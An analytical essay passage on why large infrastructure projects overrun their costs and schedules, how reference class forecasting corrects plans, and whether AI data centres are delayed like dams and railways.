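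Larger average overruns require larger estimating errors. If r stays at 0.5 and the cheapest of eight candidates always wins, the 28% average overrun for transport projects as a whole requires errors with a standard deviation of about 18% of the average cost, and the 45% average for rail requires about 24%. Errors of that size are plausible for early estimates, but it is less plausible that governments choose railways by taking the cheapest of eight interchangeable proposals.

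If all the candidates would really cost the same, r in the formula is zero and the whole apparent saving is error. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the general problem its name in decision analysis and showed that the option with the best estimate will disappoint on average even if all the estimates are unbiased. An example from the paper, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, compares three options that are all worth zero, using estimates with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. Similarly, if three designs would each cost 100 and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 10, the lowest estimate averages 91.5 and the overrun is about 9%.

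The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. If one project is far cheaper than the others, it will usually be chosen because it really is cheaper, rather than because its cost was underestimated. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results in the original paper, but this pattern remained.

Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that selection produces overruns whenever estimates have some influence on which projects go ahead, even if the cheapest isn't always chosen. They also simulated the effect with 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's investment plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as the truth, added random errors to both, and picked the 100 projects with the highest apparent ratio of benefits to costs. The chosen projects ran about 15% over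 budget with errors of 30%, and about 30% over with errors of 50%. In another simulation, which used errors of 40% and accepted only a tenth of the candidates, the average overrun was almost 40%.

Stricter selection therefore increases overruns, even though it also picks better projects. A government could fund better railways than before and still go further over budget.

These simulations assume the size of the estimation errors, so they show only what selection could do. Checking those sizes would require the true costs of the rejected projects, which were never built. Some studies also find that the ratio of benefits to costs has little effect on which projects governments approve. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that cost almost always matters because money is short, and that many ideas are dropped before anyone publishes an estimate. They acknowledge that although "we can refute the argument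 of Flyvbjerg, we cannot refute his conclusion".

Selection and deception can work together in contracting. Builders who expect changes to the design can bid low to win and then charge heavily for the changes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this the "winner's blessing". The name is a play on the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the value of a prize wins the auction and pays too much.

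### Scope change and the dispute over baselines

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers, attacked Flyvbjerg's work in a 2018 article that called its findings "fake news". Their main objection is that it measures overruns from the estimate made at the decision to build, when a project may be little more than an outline. In the years before anyone signs a contract, promoters add stations, change the route and respond to objections, and the cost of all this counts as overrun. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would measure from the contract budget instead, which gives lower figures. According to Locatelli, Love and others call the two camps "evolution theorists", who attribute overruns to changes of scope, and "psycho strategists", who attribute them to psychology and deception.

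In reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues defended their baseline as the right one for judging decisions and challenged some of the critics' evidence. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had cited five studies of American highways as larger and more reliable, but the average project in those studies cost at most a few million dollars, and two of the studies had sought out projects with overruns. They had also cited the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, for the finding that most projects came in close to their announced costs, but the institute had no data on early costs for 68% of its projects and assumed that those had no early overrun. The most damaging evidence came from Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian transport projects, which found that 95% overran, measured from the contract. Measuring from the contract excludes whatever the client added before signing, so early changes of scope can't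 explain that figure, although later ones might.

The reply is less decisive on causes. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors attribute even changes of scope to bias, on the grounds that planners should have allowed for them. That is fair as a test of whether the first estimate was a good guide to the final cost. But it makes the optimism explanation almost impossible to refute, since any growth in a project then counts as evidence for it. A client who knowingly pays for a second concert hall, and has a good reason to add it, has changed the plan but may not have misjudged the original one.

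A proper test would estimate what the original design would have cost, but the records seldom allow this. Eliasson found that Swedish planning documents may list what planners added to or removed from a project, but rarely include the cost of each change.

The Swedish data do show that costs rise mostly before the go-ahead. Eliasson followed projects from their first appearance in the national plan, correcting for growth in construction prices. By the time the projects were ready to start, their estimated costs had risen by almost 60% on average. For half of them the increase was 20% or less, so a minority with very large increases accounts for much of the average. Among 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost exceeded the go-ahead estimate by 4% on average and 1% at the median.

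Swedish planners can look very optimistic or almost perfectly calibrated, depending on whether overruns are measured from an early or a later estimate. Eliasson thinks the early estimate matters because the government hardly ever cancels a project once it is in the plan, even though the formal rules allow it. Scope then grows partly because managers have little reason to look for savings, and landowners and municipalities can demand extras in return for cooperating.

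The same pattern appears in a more extreme form in Norway. *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, a 2026 review by Andalib and Mills, describes a study of 12 projects there with exceptionally high overruns. Costs grew by about 350% on average before construction and about 45% during it. One project began as the upgrade of an old ski jump and ended as two new hills and a large arena. But the same study also found signs of deception. The first estimate for the Oslo Opera House left out necessary changes to nearby roads. The authorities later made those changes as a separate project, which cost more than the opera house.

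Costs don't always grow early in a project. Eliasson cites a study of Italian projects in which the large overruns came during construction, perhaps because cautious authorities had set generous budgets and contractors took advantage of them.

Andalib and Mills suggest that optimism and deception, where they operate, act mainly in the early phase, before the design is settled. They also give a reason why the dispute has lasted so long. Of the 108 recent papers they reviewed, 61% relied on asking people in the industry for their opinions, usually by having them rate a list of possible causes. A manager who has just overspent may sincerely blame the client's changes, much as Buehler's students blamed outside events for their lateness. Eliasson's own verdict is blunt: "We simply do not know whether optimism bias is an important contributor". (He is affiliated with the Swedish Transport Administration,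 which plans the projects, so he isn't a disinterested judge of its honesty. He argues that it gains nothing from low estimates, because its total budget doesn't depend on them.)

### What carries over to a forecast of AI

If someone modelling AI progress isn't asking anyone to approve or fund a data centre, whether errors in construction plans affect their model depends on how they arrive at construction times.

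If the modeller copies the builders' announced dates, the cause of the errors hardly matters. A date that is too early distorts the forecast equally whether the company wanted to impress investors or its engineers were hopeful. For such a model, the argument from overruns requires only that the plans of projects that go ahead tend to be too favourable, whether or not planners are systematically optimistic.

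The causes of overruns matter when the modeller estimates construction time independently. A builder's deception then doesn't affect the estimate unless the modeller uses the builder's figures for some of the steps.

Selection affects the model only if it uses figures from winning proposals. Suppose a company compares several sites with an average promised construction time of 30 months and chooses one that promises 24. If r is 0.5, the expected time is 27 months. A forecast based on the winning figure will be three months too short, and one based on the average of all the proposals will be three months too long.

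This assumes that the company chooses sites by their forecast completion dates. If it chooses by cost, selection causes delays only to the extent that proposals with understated costs also have understated schedules. The weak correlation between cost and schedule overruns for dams suggests that this effect is small, so selection may explain much of the overrun in cost but little of the delay. However, a company in a hurry might well choose the site with the earliest forecast date, and selection would then cause delays directly.

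When a project is delayed because its scope grew, a forecast of total computing power can be less wrong than the delay implies. For example, if a company doubles the size of a data centre halfway through construction, the opening may slip by a year, but the centre will then add more computing power than originally planned.

The projects' stage also matters. If the Swedish pattern holds elsewhere, a modeller who counts every announced project takes in the full error, but could avoid most of it by counting only projects with a settled design and final approval. The Swedish figures are for costs, however, and schedules may behave differently.

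A modeller can bring the planning fallacy into a model by copying a plan, which carries over the planner's optimism, or by adding up the time for permits, foundations, cooling and electrical work, which also takes the inside view. Adding a margin to the builder's date may not be enough, because people tend to adjust too little from the first number they see. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, researchers gave experienced estate agents different asking prices for the same house. The asking price shifted the agents' valuations, though they denied it.

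The main evidence on the other side comes from Buehler's observers, who predicted other people's work, as an AI modeller does, and were too pessimistic. They also used past experience more than people predicting their own work did. A modeller who draws on past experience in this way may avoid the planning fallacy, but one who studies the builders' schedules in detail could come to share the builders' point of view.

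## How reference class forecasting corrects a plan

Reference class forecasting corrects an estimate using the overruns of similar finished projects. It is the usual procedure for a modeller who wants to draw on past experience without adopting the builders' point of view. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, illustrates it with a story of Kahneman's.

Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the job would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert how long comparable teams had taken. He said about 40% had given up, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

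The expert's range of seven to ten years can mislead anyone forecasting dates, because it covers only the teams that finished. If 40% of teams never finish, half of all teams are done only when five-sixths of the finishers are, which probably happens near the end of that range. A reference class of completed projects leaves out the abandoned ones, so it shows only how late a project will be if it gets built.

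### From past overruns to an uplift

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of past projects, large enough for statistics and similar enough to the new one.
2. Calculate the overrun of each project and sort the results from smallest to largest, which gives the distribution of overruns.
3. Decide what risk of exceeding the new estimate is acceptable, and read off the uplift, the percentage to add to the estimate.

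The uplift is a quantile, a value that a given share of the past overruns don't exceed. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, define Q(q) as the smallest overrun x such that at least a share q of past projects had overruns of x or less. For an accepted risk p,

uplift = Q(1 − p)

Suppose a project is estimated to cost B and overruns by a fraction X, so its final cost is B(1 + X). With an uplift u, its budget is B(1 + u). The cost exceeds the budget exactly when X is greater than u. If the new project is like a random draw from the reference class, and u is the (1 − p) quantile of the class's overruns, the probability that it exceeds its budget is p.

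This correction assumes that the new project is like a random draw from the reference class. A forecaster who thinks the project is safer than the class can lower the uplift, but Flyvbjerg allows this only on hard evidence, since most teams believe they will do better than the last team did.

### The British rail uplifts

In 2004, Flyvbjerg and Cowi produced uplifts for the British Department for Transport, the first that a government used (*Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*). Their rail class had 46 projects, only three of them British. The others were in continental Europe and North America.

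| Accepted risk of exceeding the budget | Rail | Roads | Bridges and tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 15% | 23% |
| 40% | 45% | 24% | 26% |
| 30% | 51% | 27% | 34% |
| 20% | 57% | 32% | 55% |
| 10% | 68% | 45% | 83% |

A railway estimated to cost £1,000 million needs a budget of £1,400 million if its funder accepts a 50% risk of exceeding it, and £1,570 million at a 20% risk. Lowering the accepted risk from 50% to 10% raises the uplift, the percentage added to the estimate, by 28 percentage points for railways and 60 points for bridges and tunnels, where the worst overruns are further from the typical one.

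(The guidance's own example turns £300 million into £504 million at a 20% risk. An uplift of 57% gives £471 million. The larger figure comes from 68%, the uplift for a 10% risk, and the 2006 article repeats the slip.)

Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% level for investors with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others. But total spending depends on the average overrun, so this works only if the average is close to the median. For bridges and tunnels, the average in his earlier data was 34%, compared with 23% in the table. A government that added 23% to the budget of each of many similar bridges should expect to spend about 9% more than its total budget.

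Accepting a 20% risk of overrun produces a figure that is too high four times out of five. That is prudent for a treasury setting a budget, but it biases a forecast. A modeller could use the median as a central estimate or, better, put the whole distribution into the model.

Reference class forecasting had its first practical use in October 2004, when the engineering consultancy Ove Arup reviewed plans for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had a base estimate of £255 million and had added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. At least 60% of the rail projects in the reference class had overrun by more than 25%. Arup applied the rail uplifts and got £357 million at a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million at a 20% risk. It considered even these figures low because the uplifts were for projects at the decision to build, a stage the tram line hadn't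 reached.

For projects past that stage, Flyvbjerg's rule of thumb is to reduce the uplift in proportion to the share of the budget already spent. A railway that has spent 30% of its budget would get an uplift of 28% instead of 40%. Projects at an earlier stage need a larger uplift, but he had no data to calculate it, so planners must use their judgement, which he warns could reintroduce optimism.

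### A schedule example from Hong Kong

The British guidance gave no uplifts for time because Flyvbjerg and Cowi had too little data. The Hong Kong study gave them, using the 25 most recently completed road projects that had cost more than HK$100 million. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured time to completion from three points in the government's approval process.

| Date of the estimate | Schedule uplift at 50% risk | Schedule uplift at 20% risk |
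|---|---|---|
| Government accepts the project in outline | 26% | 75% |
| Government earmarks resources | 22% | 53% |
| Legislature approves the funds | 8% | 26% |

Suppose the government has just accepted a road in outline and plans to open it in six years, or 72 months. The road has an even chance of opening within about 91 months (72 × 1.26) and an 80% chance of opening within 126 months (72 × 1.75). If the legislature has already approved the funds and the plan allows three more years, or 36 months, the corresponding figures are 39 and 45 months. For an even chance of opening on time, the same road could thus need about a year and a half added to the plan at the outline stage, but only three months once the funds are approved.

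The average overrun from the earliest stage was 58%, more than double the median, because a few projects were extremely late. With that average, the six-year road would take 114 months. These percentages apply to the whole period from the estimate to the opening, not to construction time alone. In Hong Kong, more than half of a project's time typically passed before construction began.

### Does the method improve forecasts?

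Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested their Hong Kong cost uplifts on 18 projects. They removed one project, calculated the uplifts from the other 17, checked whether these would have covered the removed project's overrun, and repeated this for each project. The uplift for a 50% risk was enough in nine cases, and the uplift for a 20% risk was enough in 14, or 78%, close to the intended 80%. They concluded that the reference class was robust.

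The test could hardly have come out differently. If you sort any 18 different numbers and remove one of the lower nine, the median of the remaining 17 is the original tenth number, which is higher than the one removed. If you remove one of the upper nine instead, the median is the original ninth, which is lower. The uplift at a 50% risk is therefore always enough for nine projects out of 18, and under the study's definition of a quantile, the same reasoning always gives 14 for a 20% risk. The test confirms the arithmetic but can't show whether the next road will resemble the last 18.

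*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with two common alternatives. In Monte Carlo simulation, planners give a range for each part of the project and a computer combines random draws from those ranges. Earned value management extrapolates from the cost and progress of the work so far. Reference class forecasting performed best of the three at forecasting both cost and time.

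In *Reference class forecasting*, a critical review accepted for publication in October 2025, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues point out that this comparison covered a single construction project. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes for it, from construction projects in general to office finishing, and the method performed best only when the class was similar enough to the project. It also produced the most stable forecasts, but that was almost guaranteed because it makes one forecast before the work starts and never revises it. The pair's later study of 23 construction projects again favoured the method.

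Most of the other evidence in the review is favourable, with exceptions. Among 420 public buildings in Turkey, reference class forecasting gave the most accurate results before the design was ready, but simple regression did better afterwards. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no pressing reason to adopt the method, possibly because existing estimates were good. Applied to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some dams that did more harm than good, but also some worthwhile ones, leaving the portfolio's overall economic performance no better.

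Costs can still rise above an estimate that includes an uplift. In a covering note on British rail, the Department for Transport reported that estimates with the usual uplifts and contingencies still rose by 7% on average over the stages of a project. The department considered this reasonably accurate, and 7% is small beside the overruns in the original rail class, though the two figures may not be measured from the same baseline. A study that followed one Danish public project costing billions of kroner found that reference class forecasting did not improve its cost estimates at all. Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues write in *The C-BA method* that the experts on that project had let their own biased judgement influence the choice of reference class.

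There are also signs of overcorrection. A British official told Flyvbjerg and colleagues in 2012 that the allowance for optimism was turning out too high compared with actual costs. In Hong Kong, early estimates that included the planners' own contingencies tended to be too pessimistic.

A budget set at a 20% risk of overrun should be too small one time in five, so a single overspent project is little evidence for or against reference class forecasting. Judging the method would require many forecasts made with it before construction, and the outcomes of all those projects. Cantarelli and colleagues call for research on whether projects finish within their uplifted budgets.

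### Choosing the reference class

Every project belongs to many reference classes, and these can give very different forecasts. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. For example, a Swiss plan to bury nuclear waste deep underground could be compared with nuclear power stations, existing waste stores or mines.

Oxford Global Projects' *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) considered power stations, nuclear waste stores and deep mines for its reference class. The median cost overrun was 68% for power stations, 40% for stores of high-level waste, 73% for stores of less radioactive waste, and 0% for mines more than 300 metres deep. In statistical tests, the waste stores differed significantly from the deep mines but not from the power stations. The consultants therefore dropped the mines and pooled the power stations and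 waste stores.

The tests are some evidence for that choice, but with only 11 stores of each kind, they can easily miss a large difference. Of the 216 projects in the final class, 194 were nuclear power stations, so the forecast for an underground project was based mostly on reactors.

With this class, the forecast was about 14 billion Swiss francs at a 50% risk of overrun and 25 billion at 20%, against an official estimate of 12 billion. With deep mines as the class, the median uplift would have been zero and the forecast about 8 billion. The foundation that commissioned the study had already called for a larger safety surcharge on the estimate. A sponsor's preferences could matter when the choice of class changes the forecast this much, though the foundation's position doesn't make this choice wrong.

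The choice of reference class made much less difference to the schedule than to the budget. The median delay was 40% for nuclear power stations, about the same for waste stores and 50% for mines, and the differences were not statistically significant. Someone who needs only a completion date may be able to use a broader class than someone who needs a budget.

Narrowing the reference class doesn't solve the problem. In *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar. Cantarelli and colleagues report that in their data on 52 projects, matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because each class contained fewer projects. Others have tried keeping a broad class and giving more weight to the most similar projects, though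 somebody still has to judge the similarity.

Cantarelli and colleagues recommend setting clear criteria for which projects to include, and having one team produce the estimate and another apply the correction. It would also help to publish the results for several plausible classes. If all of them show a substantial delay, the choice between them matters less. A forecaster who declines to choose a class and takes the plan at face value is in effect applying an uplift of zero, which needs as much justification as any other figure.

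### Small samples and fat tails

The 2004 guidance suggests a minimum of about ten projects for a reference class, which is very few for estimating anything but the middle of the distribution. If u is the true uplift for a 20% risk, the chance that all ten projects had overruns below u is 0.8^10, or 11%, so about one class in nine would contain no overrun as large as the uplift it is used to estimate.

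The study estimated a 44% uplift for a 20% risk of overrun from only 18 Hong Kong projects, so the estimate is imprecise. If the projects are independent draws from the same distribution, the standard calculation for quantiles gives a 93% confidence interval of 31% to 68%, from the twelfth-lowest overrun to the highest. For a road budgeted at HK$1 billion, that interval is HK$370 million wide.

Larger samples reduce this error but don't remove it when the tail is fat. For the 216 nuclear projects, the uplifts are:

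| Accepted risk | Cost uplift | Schedule uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 40% |
| 20% | 202% | 104% |
| 10% | 281% | 145% |
| 5% | 427% | 163% |

Lowering the accepted risk of a cost overrun from 10% to 5% adds 146 percentage points to the uplift, and only about 11 projects exceeded the uplift for a 5% risk. A few more or fewer extreme overruns in the data could change that uplift greatly. The median is much more stable, so a fat tail is a reason to distrust only the extreme quantiles.

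The same reduction in risk adds only 18 points to the schedule figure for nuclear projects, so the forecasts of delay depend less on a handful of cases. This isn't a general rule, since delays on Hong Kong roads were more spread out than cost overruns.

Flyvbjerg and Gardner accept that nobody will add 300% to a budget. They recommend finding the most likely causes of extreme overruns and dealing with them in advance, which would "cut off the fat tail". Cantarelli and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much a given precaution should reduce the uplift. Without those figures, a planner who has taken a few precautions can justify almost any budget.

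Statistics on large projects cover more than known risks, contrary to a related complaint, because past overruns already reflect surprises that nobody could have listed. The complaint is stronger for surprises larger than any in the record, and Flyvbjerg concedes that the method may miss outcomes outside all historical precedent.

### Bigger budgets and bigger bills

Raising a budget to correct for optimism may also raise the project's cost. People in the construction business say that reserves get spent because they are available, and the 2004 guidance and the 2006 article both acknowledge this risk. If a railway would have cost £1,300 million under a tight budget, but its managers spend £1,400 million because they have it, the forecast looks accurate only because it raised the cost.

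In Hong Kong, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no strong evidence of this, since half the projects cost less than their early budgets. They still advise against handing the whole uplift to the project's managers. In their example, the contract manager controls a 10% reserve, the project manager controls another 10%, and whoever oversees all the projects controls a further 20%.

Promoters could also respond by lowering their first estimates. If a city knows that the government will add 40% and that a railway at £1,000 million will win approval, it can submit an estimate of £714 million. The resulting overruns would eventually enter the reference class and raise the uplift, but large projects take so long that this correction might lag by a decade or more.

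Neither problem arises for someone forecasting AI from outside. If a modeller privately adds nine months to a company's date, the builders don't get nine more months, and the company has no reason to change its announcement. Double counting is a greater concern. The 2004 uplifts are meant to be added to a budget that already includes the usual contingencies, because most of the budgets in the reference class probably included them. Likewise, a schedule uplift is suited to a new plan with about as much slack as the old ones had, and it would overcorrect a plan with more.

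The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) updated the British figures from 2004. According to a peer review for the department, the update added data from more than 6,500 projects in Britain and abroad. Anyone correcting the plan for a British railway today has a much larger class to choose from than Arup did.

### Projects without a precedent

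There are no completed fusion power plants to use as a reference class. In *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026) describe how programmes such as STEP, a British plan for a fusion plant, instead build a mixed class from projects of similar novelty and complexity. These include fission plants, space missions, major transport works and large science facilities such as the particle physics laboratory CERN and the experimental fusion reactor ITER.

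The mixture gives the planners an outside view, based partly on other projects that used unfamiliar technology. Its outcomes also vary widely because it draws on several fields, which is appropriate when nobody knows which field fusion will resemble. Woodruff and colleagues doubt how well risk patterns carry over from one field to another, but they consider this approach the only practical way to base a correction on evidence.

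One danger is that the result depends on the proportions of the mixture. At a 20% risk, the uplift is 57% using only the 46 railways above and 202% using only the 216 nuclear projects. If each group gets half the weight, the uplift is somewhere between about 100% and 165%; the published tables don't allow a more precise estimate. Past data can't determine the right weights, because that would require knowing how fusion plants turn out.

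The uplifts are also likely to be too small for early fusion estimates. Most are measured from the decision to build, when a project normally has a fairly detailed design, but fusion planners are estimating much earlier. Records that might show how estimates grew before that decision are often unavailable because owners keep them confidential.

Cancelled projects add to the problem because they have no final cost to put into a reference class. The National Compact Stellarator Experiment, an American fusion device, had early cost estimates that outsiders had checked. Its costs then rose so far, largely because the parts were harder to make than expected, that the project was abandoned. It resembles a future fusion plant far more closely than a railway does, but a reference class of final costs would leave it out.

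## Are data centres late in the same way?

Unlike fusion plants, many data centres have already been built, so forecasters can check how late they were. An AI data centre consists largely of identical parts, and projects of that kind have some of the smallest overruns on record. This is a good reason to doubt the assumption, made in the argument about AI, that data centres' record will resemble that of dams and railways.

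### Why repetition helps

Solar farms exceed their budgets by 1% on average and nuclear power stations by 117%, according to the Oxford Global Projects brochure. A solar farm is mostly the same panel on the same frame, repeated thousands of times. If workers fit the first row badly, they can correct the mistake in the second. The developer has usually built other solar farms, so its estimates draw on its own results, which gives it an outside view without special effort. Reactor builders meet many problems for the first time and may not build another reactor for a decade.

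Identical parts also help if each can work without the others. Suppose a campus has eight halls, each with an independent 80% chance of opening on time. The chance that all eight do is 0.8^8, or 17%, so the campus will probably miss its completion date. But on that date it will have, on average, 80% of its planned capacity. If a reactor has eight essential systems, each with the same independent chance of being ready on time, it has only a 17% chance of generating anything on time. A database of overruns would count both projects as late, though the reactor's delay matters far more.

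The advantage shrinks if all the halls depend on the same piece of infrastructure. If they share a substation that also has an 80% chance of being ready, the average capacity on the planned date falls to 64%, and there is a one-in-five chance of having no capacity.

### What repeats on an AI campus

One of the largest AI data centres is in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Its eight buildings each have about 103 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks such sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. At New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips and the AI company Anthropic uses them, the first 16 buildings average 57 MW each, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The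 buildings contain rows of near-identical racks.

The electricity supply involves much less repetition. Abilene already had a 200 MW substation, which was enough for the first two buildings. The campus also needed a 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) substation, which was still unfinished when the first building went into full operation in September 2025. Epoch doesn't report that the substation held up the later buildings, which were also unfinished, but a long delay to the substation could have affected all of them.

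A problem with one shared part can delay a whole data centre campus, however quickly the builders can repeat a hall. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes an example in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A planned Oracle campus in New Mexico was publicly scheduled to start operating in the last quarter of 2026. It was to generate its own electricity from gas, all of it delivered through one new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and the federal regulator then opened a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027.

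Builders can reuse a cooling design only until the chips change. Core Scientific, a company that prepares data centres for others to use, blamed delays partly on redesigning its infrastructure for a new generation of Nvidia chips. At xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the builders installed chillers, then an array of large fans, then a second array with bigger fans, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. A builder who has to change the design every year or two loses some of the benefit of having built the previous data centre.

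There is little sign so far that repetition speeds up the final stage of work. At New Carlisle, the time from a finished roof to a working building has ranged from about five months to nine, with the two newest buildings taking longest. But this is weak evidence of whether builders are getting faster, because nobody outside can see when the computers start running, so Epoch AI estimates the dates. It normally assumes 150 days after the roof is finished, adjusts that if cooling or power equipment is missing, and dates some buildings by the pace of earlier ones.

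### How often data centres are late

Atif Ansar, who led the study of dams, says that nine in ten data centres are delayed and that the average delay is 34%, according to Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom*. That average is within the range for other large projects and close to the 38% that Flyvbjerg's group gives for roads. Ansar adds that a two-year project "flirts with becoming a three-year" one, though a 34% delay would add only about eight months.

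Ansar co-founded Foresight Works, which sells software for managing construction schedules, and data centres are about 40% of its business. He attributes most delays to biased estimates, the problem his product addresses. The firm had access to confidential project records through private equity investors, so he may well know more than outsiders. But the article gives no sample size or baseline, and projects whose backers use a scheduling firm may not be typical.

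Ansar also thinks repetition could solve much of the problem. He says that because data centres tend to be similar, a builder can work out a careful schedule once and reuse it, but that the industry is in too much of a hurry to do so. If he is right, data centres share the physical advantages of solar farms, but their builders have not yet adopted the same planning habits.

Sightline Climate, a data intelligence firm, gives a milder figure. Of 110 data centre projects due to open in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Sims's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* gives the same percentages as shares of capacity, but they are more likely shares of projects, since Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* also counts projects. The difference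 matters because one large campus can have as much capacity as dozens of ordinary data centres.

Ansar's nine in ten and Sightline's 26% look incompatible, but they measure different things. Ansar counts any delay, whereas Sightline seems to count projects that didn't open in the year they were due. A project due in March that opens in November is eight months late and still opens in the right year. If due dates are spread evenly over the year and no delay exceeds twelve months, then

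share missing the year = average delay in months / 12

because a project that is d months late misses the year only if it was due in the last d months. Sightline reports that construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, and 34% of that is four to six months. Ansar's average therefore implies that between 34% and 51% of projects would miss their year. Sightline's own figure is 26%, or 36% including the quiet changes of date, which corresponds to an average delay of three or four months. The two sources differ by a month or two, which is much less than the headline figures suggest. (If developers favour dates late in the year, as seems likely, Sightline's figures imply a somewhat shorter delay.)

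### The dispute over 2026

Sightline's forecast for 2026 attracted more attention. Hiar (2026) reports in *Data center construction delays grow* that developers planned to finish 140 projects that year, totalling 16 GW, and that Sightline expected 30% to 50% of them to slip to 2027 or later. In February, about 5 GW of the planned capacity was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no sign of construction. With typical construction times, a project that hadn't started by late February would open in 2027 at the earliest.

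Other outlets made the forecast harsher as they repeated it. The original warning was about possible delays, but TechRadar ran the headline *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*. Sightline was tracking only nine cancelled projects in February, according to Axios, though its analyst Olivia Wang told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. Sightline also reported that a record of nearly 6 GW opened in 2025 and that 2026 was on course to beat it, so total capacity can grow quickly even when many projects miss their dates.

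In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues published SemiAnalysis's rebuttal. They first object to Sightline's list of projects, half of which were supposedly in trouble. They say the list misses much of the industry, and that two companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction for their own use. They also think it overrepresents publicly announced megaprojects by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be delayed. Another published count, from the property firm CBRE, looks closer to Sightline's but covers only the primary US markets. According to Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?*, CBRE counted 5.99 GW under construction at the end of 2025.

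Including more punctual projects lowers the percentage of capacity that is late, but not the amount. If 8 GW out of 16 GW is late, adding another 16 GW of punctual projects cuts the late share from half to a quarter, but 8 GW is still missing. The correction matters to someone judging how reliable the whole industry is, but not to someone who had counted on those 8 GW.

Their second objection is that most of the supposedly delayed capacity was never going to open in 2026. One developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open that year, but satellite images show no work on the site. Another, APR Energy, announced in June 2025 that the first phase of a 400 MW campus was due in early 2026, though it was still looking for development partners. Sometimes public estimates overstate a developer's own plans. Cloudburst, a Texas developer, planned to open 50 MW in 2026, but some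 estimates had all 1.2 GW of its campus opening that year.

Data centres are easy to announce. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests to connect more than 410 GW of large users, mostly data centres, to a grid whose record peak demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of the requested load "phantom" demand. They say it can take more than four years to go from buying land to opening a data centre, so an unknown developer who promises to do it in one year deserves little trust. They start to take a project seriously when it has at least two of land, power and permits.

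Reports of political risk can also overstate how much capacity is at stake. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned US capacity faced new risk after the November midterm elections. That is more than nine times the 20.4 GW of total power capacity at the 99 AI data centres worldwide that Epoch AI covers, and much of it was probably never going to be built. Similarly, Knuhtsen and colleagues say that local bans fall mostly on places with hardly any data centres. Maine, for example, came close to a statewide ban but had less than 5 MW planned.

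Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that experienced companies work around shortages by ordering scarce equipment before construction starts, generating their own power, holding land in several places so that they can move if a community objects, and buying prefabricated sections that need less skilled labour on site. As evidence that serious projects are on course, they point to SemiAnalysis's own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026. Over six months, the forecast changed by about 1% for data centres that the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that developers build to rent out.

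SemiAnalysis sells that forecast to investors and technology companies, and the article advertises it throughout, so the firm has a commercial interest in criticising cheaper rivals. Despite the article's tone, both firms think that most of the capacity without construction in early 2026 would not open that year. They disagree mainly about whether to call it delayed. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, was still reporting the 50% figure in late July, after the rebuttal.

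### What a stable forecast shows

SemiAnalysis's forecast discounts developers' announcements from the start, so it doesn't show that those announcements are reliable. It assigns speculative projects to 2028 or later, whatever their developers promise. The larger the discount needed to keep a forecast steady, the less reliable the announcements must be. If developers announce 20 GW for a certain year, a forecaster expects 12 GW, and 12 GW opens, then the forecast was right and never had to change, but the announcements overstated the outcome by two-thirds.

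A stable forecast can still be wrong, and a small change in a total can hide large changes to individual projects that cancel out. Knuhtsen and colleagues list as a success the prediction that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026. But they wrote in June, six months before that date, and could confirm only that the prediction matched the company's own target.

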